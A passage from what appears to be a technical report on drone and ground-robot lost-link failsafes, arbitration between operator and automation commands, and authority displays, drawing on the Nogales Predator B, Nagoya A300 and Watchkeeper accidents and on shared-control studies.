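| Data link, downwards only | Usually carries on | The screen freezes |
| Data link, both directions | Starts the data-link failsafe | The screen freezes |

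The last two rows look the same from the ground, but the aircraft is still on its route in one and going home in the other. They differ because the aircraft normally detects a lost link when regular "heartbeat" messages from the ground station stop arriving. If the heartbeats still arrive, the failsafe doesn't start, even if the operator has been looking at a frozen screen for a minute. ArduPilot has a setting for aeroplanes that also starts the failsafe when the telemetry radio reports that the ground station is receiving nothing.

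An operator can also handle the ambiguity by pressing the return button when the screen freezes. The aircraft then returns whether or not the command gets through, because the failsafe brings it back if the command doesn't. This works only if the crew set the data-link failsafe to return and the way home is clear.

Some failures do not trigger a failsafe. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* warns that some cheap receivers repeat the last stick positions when they lose the transmitter, so the autopilot cannot detect the loss. PX4 has an option to omit the failsafe notification when the stick radio drops during manual flight. The aircraft then switches to hold as though the user had commanded it. The option is meant for operations in which such a switch is expected, such as several drones flown from one station. It spares the operator an alarm, but also removes the best clue to why the stick has stopped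 working.

### Continue, hover, return, land or terminate

No single failsafe action suits every place on a route. In the table, "terminate" means PX4's flight termination, which turns off the flight controllers and can release a parachute.

| Action | Terrain | Battery | Airspace and other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Safe if the crew checked the whole route | Needs enough for the rest of the mission | Predictable to anyone who has the plan |
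| Hover or circle | Safe if the spot is clear | Drains without progress | Blocks one place |
| Return | Depends on the height and obstacles on the way home | Needs a reserve for the climb, the distance and the wind | May cross other vehicles' routes |
| Land at once | Needs clear, dry ground | Needs little | Clears the air quickly |
| Terminate | Endangers whatever is below | Needs none | Clears the air at once |

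The return failsafe begins with a climb, so if the first quadcopter at the bridge is inspecting the pier from under the deck, return would fly it into the deck. Hovering first, or flying out along a planned route, would be safer there. The ground robot can usually stop where it is, unless it is on a road or a level crossing.

According to PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)*, a fixed-wing aircraft lands by itself at the end of a return only if the crew has planned a landing pattern. Otherwise it circles indefinitely by default so that the crew can take over and land it. The crew can't do that while the link is lost, so the aircraft circles until the link recovers, another failsafe triggers or its battery runs out.

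Termination makes sense only where leaving an area would be worse than a crash, for example beside a busy airport. Even then, the aircraft should try a milder action first. The version of PX4 now in development lets the crew set an inner fence, where the aircraft can hold or return, and an outer one, where it terminates.

### Several failsafes at once

PX4 ranks its failsafe actions from least to most severe: warning, hold, return, land, disarm (which stops the motors) and terminate. If two failsafes trigger together, the aircraft takes the more severe action. For example, if the crew chose return for a lost stick radio and land for a lost data link, the aircraft lands when both links fail.

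The ranking is clear, but it doesn't reflect how dangerous each action would be in the circumstances. Landing outranks returning even when the aircraft is over a river and has plenty of battery left. A crew that chose each failsafe action separately may never have considered what happens when two are triggered together. Crews can test such combinations before a flight in PX4's simulation of its failsafe logic.

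In ArduPilot, the order in which failsafes trigger can affect what the aircraft does. A battery failsafe that triggers after a radio failsafe can change the mode again, so an aeroplane might go from its route to circling, then to a return and then to a landing sequence during one outage. An operator who worked out only the first change would be wrong about the mode by the end.

ArduPilot also describes how a failsafe programmed into the radio receiver can cancel one of the autopilot's own. Some people set the receiver to select a return mode when it loses the signal, and the autopilot treats this as an ordinary command from the pilot. If an aircraft drifts out of radio range while it is already landing because its battery is nearly empty, the receiver's command can cancel the landing, and the aircraft crashes on the way home.

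A failsafe may also be off when the operator thinks it is on. By default, PX4 only gives a warning when the battery is low. ArduPilot's low-voltage trigger for aeroplanes is off until someone enters a voltage. PX4 can also start a return when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home, but if nobody has entered the battery's capacity, it never does this and gives no warning.

The meaning of a setting can also change between software versions. In the parameter reference, setting the low-battery action to 3 makes the aircraft return at one battery level and land at a lower one. In the documentation for the development version, the same value also turns on the return based on flight time. If a crew updates the software but keeps its old settings, the aircraft could return well before the battery falls to the level they remember.

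### A return altitude that becomes unsafe

A quadcopter's return altitude is normally a height above its launch point. The default is 60 metres in PX4 and 15 metres in ArduPilot's *RTL Mode*. An aircraft already above the return altitude stays at its current height, and one below it climbs to it before flying back.

Suppose the crew launches the second quadcopter from a river bank and leaves the return altitude at 60 metres, which is 30 metres above the bridge, the tallest thing nearby. Later the operator sends the aircraft low along the river and round a bend to look at a damaged culvert, putting a wooded spur between the aircraft and the launch point.

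| Place | Metres above sea level |
|---|---|
| Launch point | 100 |
| Aircraft at the culvert | 120 |
| Top of the bridge | 130 |
| Return altitude | 160 |
| Treetops on the spur | 170 |

The spur blocks the radio, so the link drops. The aircraft climbs to 160 metres, flies straight towards the launch point and hits the trees about 10 metres below their tops. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the setting was right when the crew checked it. The link is also most likely to fail where the return is unsafe, because the hill that blocks the radio also blocks the route back.

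With a 20-metre margin, the return altitude should have been

(height of highest obstacle − height of launch point) + margin = (170 − 100) + 20 = 90 metres

Changing that one number may not be enough, because ArduPilot keeps the return below any altitude fence that is switched on. With a fence at 65 metres, the aircraft would still hit the trees. ArduPilot's *Terrain Following (in Auto, Guided, etc)* describes how the aircraft can instead hold its height above the ground during a return, using a rangefinder or stored terrain data, though stored data may leave out trees and new masts. If this quadcopter was flying a stored mission, PX4 could instead fly it back along the mission's waypoints, round the bend the way it came, but that kind of return ignores geofences.

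In the version of PX4 under development, the other types of return can plan a path around fences. If the software finds no such path, the aircraft flies directly home, and the action set for crossing a fence still applies. If that action is termination, the aircraft can shut itself down on the way home. PX4 sends the ground station a critical message when it falls back to the direct path, but the message can't arrive while the link is lost.

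### The Nogales accident

US investigators found a similar out-of-date altitude when they examined the crash of a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft, near Nogales, Arizona. US Customs and Border Protection was using it to patrol the border on the night of 25 April 2006. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency, and from extracts of the Board's factual report in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*.

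The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

| Position of the second console's lever | When the first console is flying | When the second console is flying |
|---|---|---|
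| Forward | Opens the camera's iris | Opens the engine's fuel valve |
| Middle | Locks the iris | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine |
| Back | Closes the iris | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind |

The usual position for camera work was the middle.

Soon after the pilot took over at 3 a.m., the first console froze. This had happened nine times in three months, including twice on the day of the flight before take-off, and the staff treated it as routine. The pilot decided to switch control to the second console. According to the checklist, he first had to match the second console's levers to those on the first, which meant pushing the condition lever forward. He was in a hurry and didn't use the checklist. When control moved across, the lever was still in the middle position, which cut off the engine's fuel.

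The transfer switched the lever from controlling the camera to controlling the engine. A setting that had been harmless for the camera then shut down the engine, though nobody had touched the lever at that moment. The mode change was not indirect, because the pilot had commanded the transfer, but he hadn't intended or noticed its effect on the engine.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. His head-up display normally showed engine data, but the second console wasn't set up to do so because camera operators didn't need it. Another screen listed the engine failure among several highlighted warnings that were not sorted by urgency. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped. The second console had not frozen too, but the pilot couldn't easily tell. The Board concluded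 that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

Instead he deliberately shut down the ground data terminal to start the aircraft's lost-link routine, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a stored loop until the crew restored contact. This is reasonable for a pilot who thinks the ground station is at fault, because it should keep the aircraft somewhere safe while he fixes it. The routine started, but the engine had stopped, so the aircraft glided down along the route instead of climbing. Eventually hills or the horizon blocked the radio signal, and the pilot could not reconnect. The software could not restart the engine. The aircraft hit the ground within 100 yards of a house, without injuring anyone.

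Air traffic controllers had also lost track of the aircraft. It had automatically switched off its satellite link and its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to radar, while running on battery power. The controllers expected it to be at 15,000 feet on a route it had flown during earlier lost-link events, but it was descending through unprotected airspace, and the pilot could not tell them where it was. The agency had also changed some lost-link routes without telling the controllers.

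The Board found that the agency's pilots did not know the path the aircraft would first take after losing its link. One of them had entered a lost-link altitude at launch, as required, and left it unchanged when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. He didn't understand that the aircraft would then fly too low, possibly below its reserved airspace. If the link never came back, the aircraft would circle on its lost-link route until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the loop, and the planners had given too little thought to what lay underneath.

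The Board's probable cause included the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the flight instructor required by his approval to fly. He had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, which had no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. I think the design deserves more of the blame than this finding suggests. In 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft had stopped after control was switched between consoles, though that crew restarted it. A checklist that people must follow exactly, at night, beside a frozen screen, is weak protection against a fault that has already occurred once. After Nogales, someone proposed blocking the transfer whenever the levers were in different positions, but the Board had not received enough detail to judge the change when it wrote its letter.

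### Syracuse and the Fire Scout

An MQ-9, the military version of the Predator B, crashed at Syracuse, New York, in June 2020, also because its pilot had cut off the fuel with the condition lever. Air Force investigators found that he had meant to move the flap lever. The condition lever had its usual function on that console, so this was not mode confusion, and blocking transfers between mismatched consoles would not have helped. Levers that look and feel different, or a guard over the fuel cut-off, might have prevented the crash.

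In August 2010, one of the Navy's MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopters lost its link during a test flight from Maryland. It should have turned back to its base, but it flew on for about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault. At Nogales, the lost-link routine ran but the aircraft could not carry it out. The Fire Scout was able to fly home, but its routine did not send it there, so even an operator who knew the lost-link procedure perfectly would have looked for the helicopter in the wrong place.

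### What the rules require

Aviation rules generally make the operator responsible for a safe outcome and leave the choice of action to the crew. Part 107, the US regulation for small drones, requires the remote pilot to check before flight that the control links work, and to ensure that the aircraft will not be an undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. Larger aircraft need individual approval. The Predator B's approval contained its lost-link routes, and Customs and Border Protection was supposed to share any changes with air traffic control.

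Many countries approve complex drone flights under the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) framework. PX4's inner and outer fences follow SORA's structure. An aircraft that leaves its planned area carries out a contingency procedure, such as holding or returning. If it also leaves the surrounding buffer, it carries out an emergency procedure, typically flight termination.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the first version of the US Defense Department's weapons directive, Directive 3000.09, to November 2012 and the latest revision it lists to January 2023. The 2012 text prohibits a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from selecting and engaging new targets by itself when communications degrade or fail, and it requires an interface that gives operators feedback on the system's status. The rule on lost communications covers the weapon but not the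 vehicle's route, so a vehicle could comply and still fly home at a height nobody expected.

In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego says the 2023 version of the policy ensures that weapons stay within geographic limits and that people can terminate their operation. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, so an assessor should confirm which version is in force and how it words the clauses on communications and feedback before relying on them.

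### Checks before launch, in flight and on reconnection

Before launch, the crew should:

- Read the failsafe settings from the vehicle itself, including the ones nobody changed.
- Set the return altitude by the highest obstacle anywhere the vehicle might go, and check it against any altitude fence.
- Remove the propellers, switch off the transmitter and watch the mode change, then switch it back on and practise retaking control. ArduPilot's documentation gives this test step by step.
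- Try the likely combinations, such as a lost link with a low battery.
- Tell colleagues, and air traffic control where it is involved, which route the vehicle will take if it loses its link.

A useful habit during flight is to ask what each vehicle would do if its link dropped now. The answer changes whenever a vehicle goes behind a hill, under a structure or into a new area, and the operator should then update the return altitude and lost-link action. If a screen freezes, the operator should write down the time and leave the mode switch alone unless they mean to send a command. Before moving control to another console, they should set its controls to match those on the active console and check that it shows the engine or battery data. Cutting the link to start a failsafe is reasonable only after confirming that the vehicle can still fly the failsafe routine.

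On reconnection, the operator should:

1. Read the mode that the vehicle reports, and check that the message is new, before touching the stick.
2. Check its height, position and battery, and whether any other failsafe is active.
3. Select the mode they want, even if the switch already points to it, and wait for the vehicle to report the change.
4. Make a small input and watch for the expected response.
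5. Resume the mission only if the battery covers the rest of it and the flight home, since the vehicle has been using power throughout the outage.

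## Settling conflicts between operator and machine commands

Suppose the link to the second quadcopter comes back while the aircraft is flying home. The operator selects position hold, but some condition is still triggering the software's return command. The aircraft can't do both, so the designer needs arbitration, a rule that turns competing commands into one. A poor rule can make the aircraft switch back and forth between the two commands, or do something neither the operator nor the software commanded.

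### Three grades of authority

Tessier and Dehais divide authority over a resource, such as a robot's steering, into three grades. An agent with access can use the steering when it is free. An agent with pre-emption can take the steering from the other agent at any time. An agent with guaranteed control keeps the steering until it chooses to release it. The outcome of a conflict depends on which grades the two agents hold.

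| Operator's grade | Software's grade | What happens when both want to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | Each waits for the other to let go |
| Pre-emption | Access | The operator can take over, but the software can't |
| Access | Pre-emption | The software can take over, but the operator can't |
| Pre-emption | Pre-emption | Each can take the steering back from the other |
| Guaranteed control | None while the operator holds the steering | The operator keeps it |

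Tessier and Dehais call the first row cooperation and the fourth competition. Cooperation prevents a struggle for control but relies on operators to release it. If an operator turns to another vehicle without releasing the steering, nobody is driving the robot.

Competition has no natural end, because each takeover recreates the situation that made the other side act. Suppose the ground robot's software takes the steering after two seconds without progress towards its goal. The operator, who is trying to read a sign, takes it back one second later. After two more seconds without progress, the software takes over again. The steering changes hands 40 times a minute, and the software drives for a third of that time. Nine of the thirteen operators in the French ground-robot experiment had this kind of conflict with the robot.

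### Four arbitration rules

| Rule | Who controls the vehicle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Whoever ranks higher, whenever they give a command | The higher-ranked side may be wrong |
| Last command wins | Whoever acted most recently | Control can change hands without end |
| Switching with a lockout | Whoever took over last, for at least a set time | The other side can't correct an urgent mistake |
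| Blending | Both, in proportion to their weights | The mixture may be worse than either command |

Fixed priority is easy to learn, and it suits functions where one side nearly always makes the better choice. For example, the operator should outrank the software on where to point the camera. A lower-ranked command has no effect, though, so the screen has to show that it has been overridden.

Under a "last command wins" rule, the outcome depends on the order in which commands arrive. If an aircraft turns for home at a geofence while the operator's "continue" command is still in transit, the late command cancels a return that the operator did not know about. A designer can prevent this by tagging each command with the mode shown on the operator's screen and having the vehicle reject any command whose tag does not match its current mode.

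A lockout, which makes the robot's software wait after each operator takeover, would make conflicts over control less frequent but wouldn't resolve them. With a 20-second lockout, the software would interrupt the operator about three times a minute instead of 20. It also couldn't intervene during those 20 seconds if the operator drove towards a staircase.

### When two safe commands average into a collision

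Blending adds the two commands together:

u = (1 − a) · u_human + a · u_robot

Here *u* is the command that goes to the motors, and *a* is the robot's share, from 0 (the person drives) to 1 (the software drives).

Suppose a post stands three metres in front of the ground robot. The operator steers 30 degrees to the left of it, and the software steers 30 degrees to the right, both at 1 metre per second. Either command would take the robot safely past. With equal weights, the sideways parts cancel:

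0.5 × (0.87 forward, 0.5 left) + 0.5 × (0.87 forward, 0.5 right) = (0.87 forward, 0 sideways)

The robot drives straight at the post at 87 per cent of its former speed. Slightly unequal weights don't help much. If the robot's centre has to pass at least a metre from the post and neither side changes course, every value of *a* between about 0.19 and 0.81 causes a collision, so the blend is safe only when one side has nearly all the control.

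### Giving the robot more weight when it is confident

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this approach policy blending. They showed that the formula covers many earlier kinds of assistance, including ones that switch control completely between person and robot, where *a* jumps from 0 to 1. They proposed that *a* should depend on how confident the robot is about what the person wants.

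One of their measures of confidence uses distance. If *d* is the distance to the object the robot thinks the person is reaching for, and *D* is a distance beyond which the robot has no idea, then

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

With *D* at 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.25 at 30 centimetres and 0.75 at 10.

One study compared two ways of setting the robot's share of control based on its confidence in its prediction. In the timid version, the robot's share rose with its confidence but never reached 1. In the aggressive version, the robot took over completely soon after its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students used their own body movements to steer a robot arm towards one of two objects. Each student tried both versions on easy and hard reaches, with the robot predicting either the right object or the wrong one.

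Every student was faster with the aggressive version when the robot was right and the reach was hard, but the timid version was faster when the robot was wrong. Averaged over all the tasks, the aggressive version took 19.4 seconds longer, but only because the experimenters had made the robot wrong half the time. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive version would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16 per cent of cases. That threshold is rough because the study had eight users, but it shows that the right amount of assistance depends on how often the software misjudges the person.

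Some students followed the arm's movements under aggressive assistance without realising they were no longer in control. The arm was going where they wanted, so they had no reason to notice. This kind of mode confusion stays hidden until the robot makes a mistake. When the robot did head for the wrong object, users quickly pulled the other way, which lowered the robot's confidence and returned control to them.

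Dragan and Srinivasa also proved that a blend can't trap the robot in one place unless its prediction always opposes the person's input and the weights always make the two cancel exactly. The person can therefore get the robot moving again, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will move somewhere safe.

*Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019) cites earlier work in which people preferred blending to a method that performed better, because they wanted to keep as much control as possible. It also notes that designers struggle to choose weights that are neither too timid nor too aggressive, and proposes learning the weights from users.

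### Choosing one path instead of averaging two

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, objects to blending because the software settles on its one best path before it takes account of the person. It may have known of a safe path on the left as well, but it has already discarded that path by the time it averages. He proposes scoring the person's and the robot's possible paths together:

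p(h, r, f | z) = ψ(h, r) · p(h | z) · p(r, f | z)

Here *h* is the operator's path, *r* is the robot's path, *f* is the paths of anyone moving nearby, and *z* is everything the sensors and controls have recorded. Each combination of paths gets a score, found by multiplying three factors. The first, ψ, measures how closely the robot's path agrees with the operator's. The second is high for paths the operator probably wants, and the third is high for robot paths that are safe and efficient. The robot takes its path from the combination with the highest score.

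At the post, suppose the operator steers 30 degrees left and the software slightly prefers the right. These scores are invented:

| Direction | Software's score | Agreement with the operator | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees left | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Straight ahead | Almost 0 | 0.61 | Almost 0 |
| 30 degrees right | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

When the operator steers left around a post and the software would steer right, the robot goes left. It can't go straight ahead, because agreement between the operator and the software doesn't outweigh a collision with the post.

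Trautman shows that his method reduces to linear blending if we assume that the operator wants exactly what the stick commands at that moment and that the robot has only one good path. He also proves that blending is generally worse on a combined measure of agreement, safety and efficiency, although that is the measure his own method maximises.

His method can still surprise an operator. With the scores above, the robot passes to the left of the post only if the operator steers at least about 6 degrees left. An operator who steers 5 degrees left, perhaps meaning to pass the post on that side, will see the robot turn right. A display that draws the chosen path before the robot takes it would give the operator time to object.

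Other methods interfere less. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes one that leaves the person's command alone until it would lead to an unavoidable collision. Linear blending is still a common starting point, according to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), which presents a newer probabilistic method for navigation.

### How the Birmingham switcher decides

The switcher that Chiou and colleagues built at the University of Birmingham gives one side all the steering at a time. It measures an error, *e*, which is how far the robot's speed falls short of what a route planner would expect with nothing unexpected in the way. It then smooths the error so that a brief pause doesn't trigger a switch:

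E_now = 0.06 · e + 0.94 · E_before

The researchers chose the 0.06 and a threshold of 0.07 metres per second by replaying recordings of earlier runs to find the values that best matched when people had switched by themselves. The error can't exceed 0.1, so a robot that stops completely crosses the threshold after 20 updates. A robot whose error stays at 0.05 never crosses it.

The first version switched control whenever the smoothed error crossed the threshold, and in a pilot trial it switched far too often. The second version sorted the error into overlapping categories of small, medium and large, and switched only when the error was large and the robot was not reversing. It took the steering from whichever was making poor progress, the person or the autonomous driving software.

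In the first experiment, with the simulated robot, people finished sooner when either they or the robot could switch modes than when only they could. They also solved the puzzles faster, in 34.5 seconds per set instead of 40, though practice may explain both improvements. The number of collisions did not differ significantly.

In the second experiment, the operators drove the real robot through offices in a university building to find hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood for casualties. A box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser sensor, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

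| Average per run | Manual driving only | Operator could switch | Either could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, in seconds | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| Workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Switches | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

People who could switch between manual driving and autonomy themselves were significantly faster than people who could only drive manually. Letting the software switch too brought no further gain, which Chiou and colleagues attribute mainly to conflict between the operator and the software over control. The planner's goal was the centre of each office. When an operator drove closer to a sign to read it, the robot stopped making progress towards that goal, and the software treated this as a sign that the operator was struggling and took over. The operator then took back control, and the cycle could start again. The software could not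 switch again for a couple of seconds after each change, but the conflict lasted longer.

The switch counts fit this account. The software made 3.4 switches per run, and the operators made about 2.6 more per run than when only they could switch. If all the extra switches were reversals, the operators undid about three-quarters of the software's switches. Runs with more software switches also took longer, but Chiou and colleagues point out that the software may have switched more often for operators who were doing badly.

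### Adding the operator's attention and intent

The software took over because it had no information about the operator's new goal. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues gave it two more kinds of information in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022). One program used a webcam to estimate whether the operator was looking at the screen, based on the angle of their head. A second program estimated which place the operator was driving towards, based on the robot's direction and its distance from each possible goal.

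The new switcher checks its rules in order and follows the first one that applies:

1. If the operator is looking away and the robot is driving itself, it carries on.
2. If the operator is looking away while driving manually, the software takes over, unless the robot is standing still at something the operator seems to be exploring.
3. If the operator is driving manually and seems to be exploring, the software leaves them alone.
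4. Otherwise, the earlier rules about error and reversing apply.

Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site with both versions, in varying order.

| Average per run | Earlier switcher | Hierarchical switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Switches by the software | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Switches by both sides | 28.2 | 16.4 |
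| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time, in seconds | 283 | 272 |

Conflicts fell by 52 per cent by the experimenters' count and 57 per cent by the participants'. Ten people had no collisions with the new version, compared with five before. Time and workload did not change significantly. The experimenters counted what they believed to be conflicts, so their count could be biased, but it agrees closely with the participants' own reports.

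The improvement still left about one conflict a minute. Panagopoulos and colleagues tested the two additions together, so the result doesn't show which helped. The software also relied on prior knowledge of the area to recognise exploration, and it might still interrupt an operator who stopped to look at something unexpected. The webcam adds another risk, because the software may take over the steering when an operator glances down at a paper map while driving.

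### Nagoya, 1994

The Birmingham operators could at least see when control of the robot switched. On 26 April 1994, a pilot and the autopilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R worked against each other through different parts of the aircraft as it approached Nagoya, Japan. The first officer was flying by hand when, at about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which is used to break off a landing and climb. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it, but it stayed active. Shortly afterwards the crew engaged the autopilots, which began the climb, and the first officer pushed the control column forward to keep descending.

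The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the tail. The autopilot could also tilt the whole horizontal stabilizer, the larger surface that the elevators are attached to. As the first officer pushed the nose down with the elevators, the autopilot tilted the stabilizer from about 5 degrees nose-up to about 12, close to its limit. The two inputs largely cancelled each other out for about half a minute, and the aircraft kept descending. The first officer was using up his control over the nose to hold the aircraft steady, even though his push seemed to be working.

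The crew then disconnected the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. Automatic stall protection added thrust, and with the stabilizer in that position, the thrust drove the nose up. The captain took over but couldn't push the nose down. It rose to more than 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

This blend was unintended: the crew and the autopilot each controlled a different surface, and no rule decided which had authority over the aircraft's pitch. The autopilot at Nagoya treated the pilot's push as a disturbance to correct, whereas the robot arm in the earlier study treated a person's pull as a sign of its own error. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard on the column in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. Disconnecting the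 autopilot earlier would have limited the stabilizer's movement, but the crew would still have needed to know the stabilizer's position.

### Watchkeeper WK050, 2018

An automatic go-around also clashed with a crew's command in the crash of a British Army drone, Watchkeeper WK050, near Aberporth in Wales on 13 June 2018, but this time the crew's command overrode the go-around. UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* summarises the official report, which the Ministry of Defence (2019) released without some of the contractor's technical details.

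The drone landed beyond its planned touchdown point and veered to the right. Its computer did not register the landing, so near the end of the runway the drone automatically aborted the landing, raised engine power and climbed away. At 40 feet, the pilot cut the engine, and the drone came down in a tree. The report concluded that cutting the engine caused the accident.

Cutting the engine makes sense when a drone is running off the runway, but at 40 feet it removes the power the drone needs to climb. If the pilot believed that the drone was still on the ground, or that it could not climb safely, the abort and the engine cut were based on different assessments of the landing. A prominent message such as "ABORTING LANDING: CLIMBING" would help a pilot who thought the drone was still on the ground. To judge whether it could climb safely, the pilot would also need to see its speed and climb rate.

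The designer could instead block the engine cut during an automatic climb. That would probably have saved this drone, but it would take away the crew's last means of stopping a drone that was climbing towards people. The crash site was less than a mile from a school holding a sports day. Requiring a second press within a few seconds would preserve the crew's authority and give them a moment to read the message, but it would cause a short delay when the cut is urgent.

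The two accidents show that giving either the operator or the machine the final say is not enough. The autopilot at Nagoya kept commanding a climb against the pilot's inputs, while the Watchkeeper's software yielded to its operator at once. In both cases, the software's mode did not match the operator's understanding of whether the aircraft was landing.

### What a push on the stick does

Open-source autopilots follow different rules when someone moves the stick during an automatic flight home. These are the usual defaults:

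| Aircraft and software | Effect of pushing the stick during the return |
|---|---|
| Quadcopter with PX4 | Beyond 30 per cent of full travel, ends the return and gives the pilot control |
| Quadcopter with ArduPilot | Doesn't change the path, though the pilot can shift the landing spot later |
| Aeroplane with ArduPilot | Adds the pilot's input to the autopilot's |

Under PX4's rule, the operator at the bridge would have stopped the return by pushing the stick, without learning that it had begun. The aircraft would have responded normally, and the battery would have kept draining. But when the battery is critically low, moving the stick doesn't end the failsafe in PX4.

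After an override, a PX4 quadcopter stays under the operator's control when the stick goes back to the centre, unlike the robot in the French experiment. The operator then has to remember to restart the return.

How far the operator must move the stick to override the machine also matters. If the threshold is too low, an accidental nudge can cancel a failsafe, and if it is too high, a small, careful correction has no effect. PX4 lets crews change the threshold or switch the override off, so an assessor should test the stick on each vehicle instead of relying on the defaults. All vehicles in a mixed fleet should follow the same rule where possible. Otherwise, the screen needs to show what the stick will do on the selected vehicle.

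### Control requests between ground stations

Two people at different ground stations can also send conflicting commands. Suppose an analyst joins the bridge mission to work the first quadcopter's camera. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft from different stations, defines five levels of access:

| Level | What the station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the aircraft's data through another station |
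| 2 | Receive the data directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control the camera or other payload |
| 4 | Control the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control the aircraft, including launch and recovery |

A station requests a level for an aircraft or payload, and software that represents the aircraft replies with the level it grants. The analyst could hold level 3 for the camera while the operator holds level 4 or 5 for the flight. The levels keep the two functions separate, but the crew still needs a rule for when two people want the same function.

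MAVLink, the message protocol that PX4 and ArduPilot use, labels each message with its sender. Unless someone restricts which stations can command a vehicle, several can do so, and the most recent command takes effect. ArduPilot has a setting that makes a vehicle accept commands from only one station number. This prevents conflicts, but it also stops a colleague at another station from taking over if the first one freezes.

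A newer MAVLink command lets stations negotiate control of a vehicle. The station in control chooses whether others may take over without its approval. If they may, the vehicle grants another station's request at once. Otherwise, it refuses the request and notifies the station in control, which can then allow the takeover. The vehicle also broadcasts which station has control. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, the station in control chooses between giving others pre-emption and keeping guaranteed control for itself.

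Guaranteed control needs an expiry rule in case the owner's computer fails. The vehicle could end the owner's control after 30 seconds without a message from the owner, unless a failsafe is flying it by then. Before granting a transfer, the vehicle should also compare the new station's control settings with the old ones, because a mismatched lever stopped the engine at Nogales.

### Who prevails, for how long, and what each side learns

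The following rules for the four-vehicle mission are proposals, and the times need testing.

| Conflict | Who prevails | For how long | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator cancels the first quadcopter's return before the second battery limit | Operator | Until the second limit | "Staying. Return locks at 15%." |
| Operator drives the ground robot off its route to read a sign | Operator | Until they press RESUME | "You are steering. Route paused." |
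| Operator steers the fixed-wing aircraft towards a hill | Software | Until the path is clear for three seconds | "Avoiding hill. Stick ignored." |
| Analyst and operator both want the camera | Current holder | Until they release it or their station is silent for 30 seconds | "Analyst requests camera." |

The operator's command takes priority when the operator is likely to know something the software doesn't, such as the reason for stopping at a sign. The software's command takes priority when seconds matter and its sensors are reliable, but if those sensors are often wrong about hills, the operator needs a way to override them.

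How long the winner keeps control should depend on the reason for the conflict as well as on elapsed time. If the operator cancels a return triggered by a battery limit, the software should not start another until something changes, such as the battery reaching the next limit. This rule stops the cycle of returns and cancellations, which a fixed lockout only slows, and lets the software respond immediately to a new danger.

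The software also needs information about the operator's current goal. The Birmingham switcher interrupted people because it was still measuring progress towards the old goal. One solution is to estimate the operator's intent, but an "inspecting here" button would be simpler and more certain, if operators remembered to press it.

These rules won't settle every conflict. If the operator and the software reverse each other twice within 30 seconds, the software should stop switching, put the vehicle in the safest holding behaviour available and ask the operator what to do. A quadcopter that has reached its last battery limit can't wait for an answer, so it should keep flying home and tell the operator why.

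## Showing who has authority over each vehicle

An arbitration rule is of little use to operators who can't see which side currently has control. At the bridge, the quadcopter's label read RETURN both before and after the cancel button stopped working. An alert when the button stopped working would have helped, but an operator who missed it, or who came on shift a minute later, would have needed an indicator that stayed on the screen.

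### Five questions for each function

Authority applies to individual functions, so a vehicle's steering and its camera need separate entries on the display. Each entry has to cover five questions, and leaving out any one of them makes a particular mistake more likely.

| Question | Mistake if the display leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Who controls it now? | Pushing the stick of a quadcopter that is flying itself home |
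| Who may take it, and how? | Relying on a cancel button that has stopped working |
| What is the vehicle trying to do? | Taking a turn for home as part of the stored route |
| What will change the mode next? | Starting a close inspection two minutes before an automatic return |
| How old is this information? | Treating a frozen screen as live |

Authority over a vehicle may lie with the operator, the software, a colleague at another station or nobody. The display needs an explicit label for "nobody", because a blank space could also mean that the data is missing.

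### Requested, armed and confirmed modes

When an operator presses HOLD, the message may get lost, or the vehicle may refuse it, accept it but wait for some condition, or change mode at once. If the screen changes its label to HOLD as soon as the operator presses the button, all four cases look the same. A safer display goes through separate stages:

1. "HOLD requested" appears, and the old mode stays on the screen as the active one.
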